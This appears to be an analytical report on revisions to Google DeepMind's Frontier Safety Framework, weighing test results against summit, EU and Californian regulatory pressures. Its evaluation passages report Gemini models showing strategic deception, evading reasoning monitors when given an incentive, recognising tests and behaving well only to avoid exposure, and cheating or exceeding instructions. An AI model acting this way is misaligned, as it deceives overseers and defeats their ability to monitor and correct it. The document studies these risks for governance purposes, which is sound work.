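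DeepMind used the hacking tests to estimate how much a model would reduce the cost of an attack. Its researchers examined more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and asked one or two specialists about each. The specialists estimated the cost of each stage, and the researchers estimated how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate. DeepMind was therefore still estimating costs after it had deleted the tenfold cost reduction from the framework, and it could have kept a published figure to compare its estimates with.

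Gemini 3 Pro's answers about weapons were generally accurate but added little to what a person could find online. Their main benefit was saving time. Outside testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users but helped others little and sometimes made them less effective. DeepMind also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from AI models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a trial is better evidence than a written test because it also tests practical laboratory skill.

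On most measures in the manipulation study, Gemini 3 Pro changed participants' beliefs and behaviour more than printed arguments did. It used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective.

The AI research tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering problems that take people several hours each. DeepMind left out two that required internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest.

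DeepMind inferred from these scores that the model was "not yet capable of substantially accelerating" AI progress. It based this judgment on what the model could do, although version 3.0 defines the acceleration level by what a model "has been used" for.

DeepMind argued that Gemini 3 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm through misalignment. The company's researchers had concluded that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. One stealth test put the model in a customer support job where it could work faster by breaking rules that another system checked only occasionally. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth tests, so it fell well short of that standard.

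Outside testers nevertheless found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its behaviour. This argument was reasonable in November 2025, but it would weaken as models got better at hiding what they do.

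DeepMind also did not name its testers, though it said it had chosen specialist independent groups. One critic, writing on Mowshowitz's newsletter, objected that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts when Google released the model.

DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with only a summary of its test results. The model reached the same cyber alert threshold. DeepMind reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro on tests of AI research and misalignment, but considered the model too inconsistent to reach the thresholds in those areas. The company's frontier safety page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro after version 3.1 of the framework was added in April.

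### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google announced a restricted first release of Argon to cybersecurity organisations in its Fairwind Program. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that paying API customers and subscribers to Google's Ultra plan would get access next. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release.

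The safety report followed in October and runs to 217 pages, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google wrote that it could not rule out "the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds:

- the critical level for cyberattacks
- the critical level for weapons, because of the model's biological knowledge
- the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

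"Unmitigated" means without Google's safeguards. "Approaching" is harder to interpret. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, DeepMind had described a category for models when it could not rule out that they had reached a critical level. A model that may be approaching a level could still be below it. Mowshowitz read the findings more strongly, as showing that Argon's capabilities might have crossed key thresholds.

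The distinction matters in practice because version 3.1 requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical level, but only a response plan when it triggers an alert. Google's summary does not make clear which of these Argon's results required.

Google's announcement helps explain its concern about cyberattacks. Google said Argon can find a critical software flaw, confirm that it is real and repair it without human help. An attacker needs the first two abilities as much as a defender does. Argon found a serious vulnerability in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide that earlier leading models had missed. It scored 68 per cent on CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws, which tied for first place. In tests by Wiz, a security company, Argon also did better than Google's specialised cyber model at finding weaknesses in live web systems and proving that they could be exploited.

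Google DeepMind wrote about 11 pages on the assessment of the harmful manipulation level, although it was not one of the thresholds in question. Independent outsiders tested the model for manipulation, weapons and cyberattacks.

Google added an assessment of how far AI had automated research inside Google DeepMind, and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration". AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people were still involved. This assessment gives better evidence about acceleration than RE-Bench, which covers only a handful of well-defined tasks, but the evidence can come too late to act on.

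The results on monitoring are more worrying. DeepMind had found that 99.98 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible. Argon's reasoning is also readable by default, but according to Mowshowitz's summary, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance offers some protection, since a model that needs to reason at length to do something harmful is more likely to reveal it.

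Google also assessed Argon's tendency to cheat, exploit badly specified tasks and exceed its instructions. This partly answers the Future of Life Institute's earlier observation that DeepMind tested capabilities and not tendencies. The assessment also matters because version 3.1 lets DeepMind accept a misalignment risk if a model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. Gemini 3 Pro had sometimes noticed that its surroundings were artificial, but DeepMind found no examples of it deliberately underperforming. Mowshowitz found evidence both for and against this awareness affecting Argon's results. In one test, Argon reasoned that it must not carry out an act of sabotage because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI. Good behaviour for that reason is weak evidence of what the model would do when it thinks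 nobody is studying it.

To guard against misuse, Google first filters the training data and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. When people use the model, automated classifiers check for misuse, and some of them examine the model's internal activity. After release, Google monitors accounts and can take action against them. Internal and external red teams tested the protections against cyber and weapons misuse.

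Google monitors Argon's reasoning and actions to guard against the model itself. A dedicated team responds to warnings, and the monitors can also stop the model. Google says it avoids training Argon against these monitors, as its researchers advised in April 2025.

Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but found parts of it frustrating. Google often gave scores without enough context for him to interpret them, and sometimes changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. He also noted that companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then make an overall judgement, which works only if they take safety seriously. Argon's assessment still depends on such judgement, because its most important conclusion is that Google cannot rule something out.

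### Whether the weapons alert changed the threshold

The reworded weapons threshold in version 3.0 is the clearest candidate for a lesson from testing. Deep Think reached the alert threshold by 1 August 2025, and DeepMind published the new wording less than eight weeks later. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold in November.

Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a benchmark about planning DNA cloning experiments, and about equally well on one about troubleshooting virology lab work. DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert "under the updated FSF", which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The change in the measure therefore probably explains at least part of the difference in alert results.

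DeepMind says it changed the test because it now assesses the additional harm a model would cause, whereas it used to focus more on capability in isolation. This is a good reason. Answering difficult biology questions is necessary for some kinds of harm but far from sufficient, and Deep Think had triggered a warning that further analysis did not support.

However, an early warning is supposed to come before a model reaches the critical level, so the alert may have been working as DeepMind intended when Deep Think triggered it without being at that level. A company that recalibrates its alert after every such result will gradually lose the safety margin. DeepMind has not published how Gemini 3 Pro would have fared under the old measure, which would have shown how much the change mattered.

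Later results count somewhat in DeepMind's favour. The revised measure raised a concern about Argon's biological knowledge within about a year, so the revision had not made the threshold unreachable. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro both triggered the cyber alert, the most persistent warning, after the rewording in version 3.0. This is some evidence that DeepMind did not intend version 3.0 to remove inconvenient warnings.

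Deep Think may have prompted the change. The timing, the stated reason and the different treatment of the next model fit together better here than for any other revision. But DeepMind has not said so, and Flynn and colleagues referred only to lessons from implementing previous versions.

### Changes with weaker links to results

Version 3.0 also extended the approval requirement to every external release, which closed the gap exposed by Google's use of "experimental" and "preview" labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staff may have noticed the problem when they tried to apply the old rule, though DeepMind has not said so.

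DeepMind added the manipulation threshold in September 2025, before it had published any assessment of a Gemini model against that level. Gemini 3 Pro's results came two months later, so they could not have been the reason for adding it.

The test results also weaken the suspicion that DeepMind made its instrumental reasoning levels for misalignment merely illustrative in September 2025 so that it could release its models. The models apparently were not close to reaching those levels. Gemini 3 Pro performed much like the Gemini 2.5 models on the stealth and awareness tests, and solved only four of the 15.

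DeepMind restored one of those levels as a tracked level in April 2026, shortly after Gemini 3.1 Pro made progress on misalignment tests. DeepMind may have concluded that misalignment was becoming urgent. The tracked level for weapons also fits the Deep Think episode, since it lets the company deal with a model that could cause significant harm without reaching the critical level. DeepMind has not connected either level with a particular model.

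### Decisions under the revised rules

Before Argon, DeepMind kept concluding that its models were below the critical levels, so the framework was only lightly tested. It launched Gemini 3 Pro with safeguards against cyber and weapons misuse as a precaution. The decision went through "Google's internal decision making processes", which the report did not identify.

Argon is the better test. Google limited the first release to a small group of known organisations, which is easier to supervise than the public. This also gives defenders time to repair flaws before others can use the model to look for them. Google said a phased approach was necessary to release such capabilities safely. But version 3.1 of the framework does not require a phased release, and Google could have made the same decision without a framework.

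The restricted release was also more permissive in that its recipients were to use Argon without cyber guardrails. They could have it without an approved safety case only because Google itself judged that the model was approaching the critical cyber level but had not reached it.

Partners had access to Gemini 4 Argon before the safety report appeared in October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the public on 13 October, the date of the latest model card. Google has since opened the model to API customers and subscribers to a $100-a-month plan, according to Willison's weblog (2026, *45 posts tagged “gemini” and “llm-release”*).

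The revised rules had a more visible effect on how Google assessed loss of control. Version 3.1, unlike 3.0, requires a broad assessment of the remaining risk when a model reaches the tracked level for stealth. Google carried out this assessment for Argon, although it said only that the model might be approaching that level.

But testing also showed that Argon could often evade monitoring of its reasoning, and the current framework has no threshold for that. DeepMind had dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, its marker for the failure of monitoring, six months before Google released the model. Under version 2.0, Google would have had to say whether Argon reached Level 2. It would not necessarily have done so, because that level also required a risk of significantly undermining human control.

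## Summits, regulation and other outside pressures

Google DeepMind published every version of its framework close to an outside deadline. Version 1.0 came out four days before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and version 2.0 six days before the Paris summit in February 2025. Version 3.0 followed seven weeks after new European duties took effect, and version 3.1 was the first published after a Californian law took effect. Any of these events could have led DeepMind to revise the framework, even if it had learned nothing from using the previous version.

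### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Google, had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain how it had chosen them. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds. If safeguards could not keep it there, the company would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish a framework covering these commitments before the Paris summit, and to explain publicly any later change in its approach.

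DeepMind did not strictly need a new version to meet the deadline. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) says that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and DeepMind had already published one. But signatories had also promised to explain how their safeguards would keep risks within the thresholds, and version 1.0 did not match safeguards to thresholds.

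The final Seoul text cannot have shaped version 1.0, because DeepMind published first, though DeepMind may have seen drafts. The British government had already encouraged developers, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. DeepMind's target of putting version 1.0 fully in place by early 2025 also roughly coincided with the Paris summit.

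The text of version 2.0 matches some of the eight numbered commitments much better than others.

| Seoul commitment | What version 2.0 contained | Match |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Regular tests, with assessment before and during training "where appropriate" | Good |
| II. Set and explain thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples | Seven critical levels, but no account of when a risk becomes intolerable | Partial |
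| III. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Security levels for misuse and a safety-case procedure, but nothing yet for Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Good |
| IV. Proceed only if the remaining risk is below the thresholds, and stop altogether in the extreme | Approval required for general release, but pausing optional | Partial |
| V. Keep improving the methods | A list of future research | Good |
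| VI. Assign roles and resources | Three councils, named as examples | Partial |
| VII. Report publicly on implementation, and share more with governments | An aim to inform governments in some cases | Weak |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | External evaluators whom DeepMind "may" use | Weak |

DeepMind's critical levels mark the point where risk is "heightened", which is a lower bar than intolerable. DeepMind said it had chosen them conservatively and that it was unclear to what extent reaching one would lead to real harm. Setting a threshold early is cautious, but readers could not tell which risks DeepMind would refuse to take.

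DeepMind's promise to inform governments was also narrow. The company aimed to share information with them if a model at a critical level posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If it judged its safeguards adequate, it had no reason under this rule to tell a government that the model had reached that level.

The Seoul commitments also apply to each company regardless of what the others do, which is hard to reconcile with version 2.0's condition about other developers.

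Version 2.0 improved most on version 1.0 in matching safeguards to thresholds. The Paris deadline may well have encouraged DeepMind to finish that work by February, but the company had already promised it in May, before the Seoul announcement. The commitments also don't explain what DeepMind decided, since they did not require SL2 for models useful in biological attacks or any threshold for deceptive alignment. DeepMind could probably have done less without consequence, since The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories had not fulfilled every part of the commitments.

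Changes in the technology may explain some of the revised framework better than the summit does. Tom Lue, DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor that models which improve their answers by computing for longer represented "a different type of capability". He said these models and the arrival of agents meant that evaluations and safeguards had to change. Helen King, DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, said the new reasoning models might make it easier to see how a model works, and compared them to a pupil who has to explain an answer in an exam.

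King's remark fits version 2.0's reliance on monitoring a model's written reasoning. DeepMind could have learned this from watching the whole field, without applying version 1.0 to anything, and that would still count as learning. However, Lue and King did not link their remarks to particular clauses.

Competition is a better explanation for the weakening of the promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that the experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or abandoning such promises, which they called "moving the goalposts". All four rivals had the same commercial reason to loosen their promises. They could also have concluded independently that the old ones were badly designed, but DeepMind has not cited any evidence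 that pausing would be less useful than it thought in 2024.

### The change to Google's AI Principles

On the day DeepMind published version 2.0, Google revised its AI Principles, the company-wide rules it had adopted in 2018. In the old principles, Google (2024) had promised to establish "specific application areas we will not pursue". These included weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The new principles contain no such list.

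Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced both changes, does not mention weapons or surveillance. Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that international bodies now offered common standards. It also referred to a "global competition" for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead. Companies and governments with shared values, it said, should work together to support national security. Google said it would now assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks, and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

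Human Rights Watch criticised the decision, arguing that it showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. The new test is harder to check. An outsider who finds a weapons contract can show that a company broke a promise not to build weapons, but a company that promised to weigh benefits against risks can nearly always say that it did. Google could reply that a flat ban would also exclude defensive work for democratic governments, which will use AI in their armed forces whether or not Google supplies it.

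In the post, Google wrote that "experience and research over recent years" had deepened its understanding of AI's potential and risks, which is very close to how DeepMind explained version 2.0 of the framework. But it also attributed the new principles partly to geopolitical competition. When Google describes a change as the result of experience, other motives may have contributed as well.

The shared date does not show that competition or geopolitics produced version 2.0. The old pledges limited what Google itself would build, while the framework deals with criminals, terrorists, thieves and uncontrollable models. DeepMind also made some of its rules stricter that day. The reasoning in the two documents is similar mainly where DeepMind made its safeguards depend on what other developers did.

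### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that following the code is voluntary, that independent experts prepared it, and that the European AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025. Google said at the end of that month that it would sign the code.

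The chairs who led the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter expected it to apply to five to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model it would cover. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

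Under the code, a company identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process until they are. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Version 2.0 already dealt with the first three in some form. DeepMind added harmful manipulation ten weeks after the code came out, and attributed the addition to its own research.

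| What the code requires | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the four named risks | All except manipulation | All four, but the levels for undermining human control are only illustrative | All four |
| Criteria for acceptable risk | No full list | Listed, except for misalignment | Listed, including for the stealth level |
| Regular review of the framework | "Periodically" | Updated at least once a year | Reviewed at least once a year |
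| Allocation of responsibility | Three councils, named as examples | No named body | Responsibilities "clearly defined", but no named body |
| Estimates of when models will reach the next tier of risk | None | None | None |
| A log of how and why the framework changed | Some reasons in footnotes | Dates only | A list of changes, with a purpose for one |

The wording of version 3.0 is closer to the code's than the table suggests. Both divide risk assessment into identification, analysis and a decision about acceptance, in that order. Google DeepMind wrote that it need not repeat steps where an earlier assessment is "still appropriate", an exemption that the code grants in almost the same words. It also promised an early update if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework was no longer adequate, which is the code's test for when a company must reassess its framework.

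DeepMind also began to use the term "post-market monitoring", which comes from product regulation and means tracking how a product performs after its release. In a passage about reviewing the framework, it used "systemic risk" without defining the term, although it wrote "severe risk" almost everywhere else. You would expect a stray legal term like this if somebody had adapted a regulatory text. Together, the similarities leave little doubt that Google wrote version 3.0 with the code in mind.

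But the code does not explain every change in version 3.0, and some changes went against it. A company following the code has to justify its criteria for accepting a systemic risk, and loss of control is one of the risks it must assess. Yet DeepMind reduced its thresholds for undermining human control to illustrations, with no such criteria. It may have relied on its thresholds for AI research to address loss of control, but a company concerned only with compliance would have had little reason to downgrade the thresholds for undermining human control.

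The code also cannot explain why DeepMind deleted the sentence about pausing, two months after the code came out. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must base decisions about development, as well as release and use, on whether the risks are acceptable.

DeepMind has also left out some of what the code requires. It publishes no estimate of when its models will reach the next tier of risk. The code requires a company to record "how and why" it changed its framework, but DeepMind's log for version 3.0 lists dates without reasons. The announcements supply some of the reasons, and Google may have given the AI Office a fuller document than the one on its website. But Google also promised in the 2024 Seoul commitments to explain changes publicly, and DeepMind falls short of that promise when it changes a rule without doing so.

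### California's law and version 3.1

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish a justification for any material change. The framework must cover, among other things, thresholds for catastrophic risk, internal governance, risks from a company's own use of its models, and the protection of unreleased weights against theft or unauthorised modification, including by insiders.

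Several unexplained changes in version 3.1 fit this list well. DeepMind added a section on governance and extended its security measures to unauthorised modification of the weights. It also changed from updating the framework every year to reviewing it, which is closer to the law's requirement. A footnote cites the compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53, so DeepMind's staff had evidently looked at how a competitor was responding to the law.

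European rules may have contributed to the same changes. DeepMind published version 3.1 fifteen weeks before the Commission could begin enforcement. In the new governance section, it says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". This closely matches a duty in the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, to "clearly define, assign and document" responsibilities "across all organizational levels".

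The code may also explain Security Level 2+, whose origin DeepMind has never described. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, and Security Level 2+ adds protection against these same two groups. A company improving its security after a failed test might have chosen the same groups, but it could probably also have explained why it stopped short of SL3.

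Version 3.1 moved away from the code's language in one respect, replacing "systemic risk" with "significant and severe risk." DeepMind may have wanted to keep a European legal category out of a document that also has to meet California's requirements. It may also only have been making its terms consistent, since it had just defined significant and severe harm for its two kinds of threshold. DeepMind kept the term "post-market monitoring" and used it more often, so it was not removing all of the code's language.

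### How to separate compliance from learning

A company can learn something while complying with a rule, partly because the people who write such rules learn from companies. The chairs of the European code say they drafted it in several rounds, with feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts. The code's central document, the safety and security framework, also adapts something companies had already invented. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats "safety and security framework" as a new name for documents like DeepMind's.

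The influence is easy to trace in METR (2025), a model framework for an imaginary developer that draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on METR's own survey of existing company policies, including DeepMind's. If DeepMind adopts a practice that several companies have tried and a group of experts has then written down, it can learn from those companies' mistakes.

For the same reason, agreement between the code and the framework is weak evidence that either is right. If developers persuaded the drafters to accept their existing methods, DeepMind could later cite the code to support its own ideas. The drafters may also have adopted a method because it was common, without knowing whether it worked.

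A legal duty can make learning routine. The code requires companies to take account of serious incidents and of what they observe after a release. In version 3.1, DeepMind says that it tries to learn from post-market monitoring and that the results help improve its tools, training and policies. It may have added this passage to satisfy a regulator, but if it does the monitoring, it will learn things that tests before release would miss.

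OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the European code, so comparing them with DeepMind helps separate the explanations. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute was still comparing the code with frameworks that the two companies had published before it, in April and May. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* noted that Anthropic's did not address manipulation at all. Signing the code had therefore not forced either company to add a public threshold for manipulation within four months. DeepMind did add one, which gives some support to its claim that its own research led to the change. But Google may simply have preferred to put everything in one document, whereas Anthropic wrote a separate one for California.

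Internal documents would settle the question better. If DeepMind's staff proposed a manipulation threshold in a draft written before the European drafters named the risk, the code could not have been the original reason for it. For Security Level 2+, a penetration test or insider incident that led staff to ask for more protection would be relevant evidence. If the first proposal came from lawyers comparing the framework with SB 53, the compliance explanation would be much stronger.

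If European or Californian legislators dropped a requirement and DeepMind kept the matching safeguard, that would suggest the company values the safeguard for its own sake. DeepMind's next yearly assessment of the framework is due by April 2027, if the year runs from the publication of version 3.1. DeepMind could publish that assessment, with sensitive details removed, to show whether test results or legal advice led to each change.
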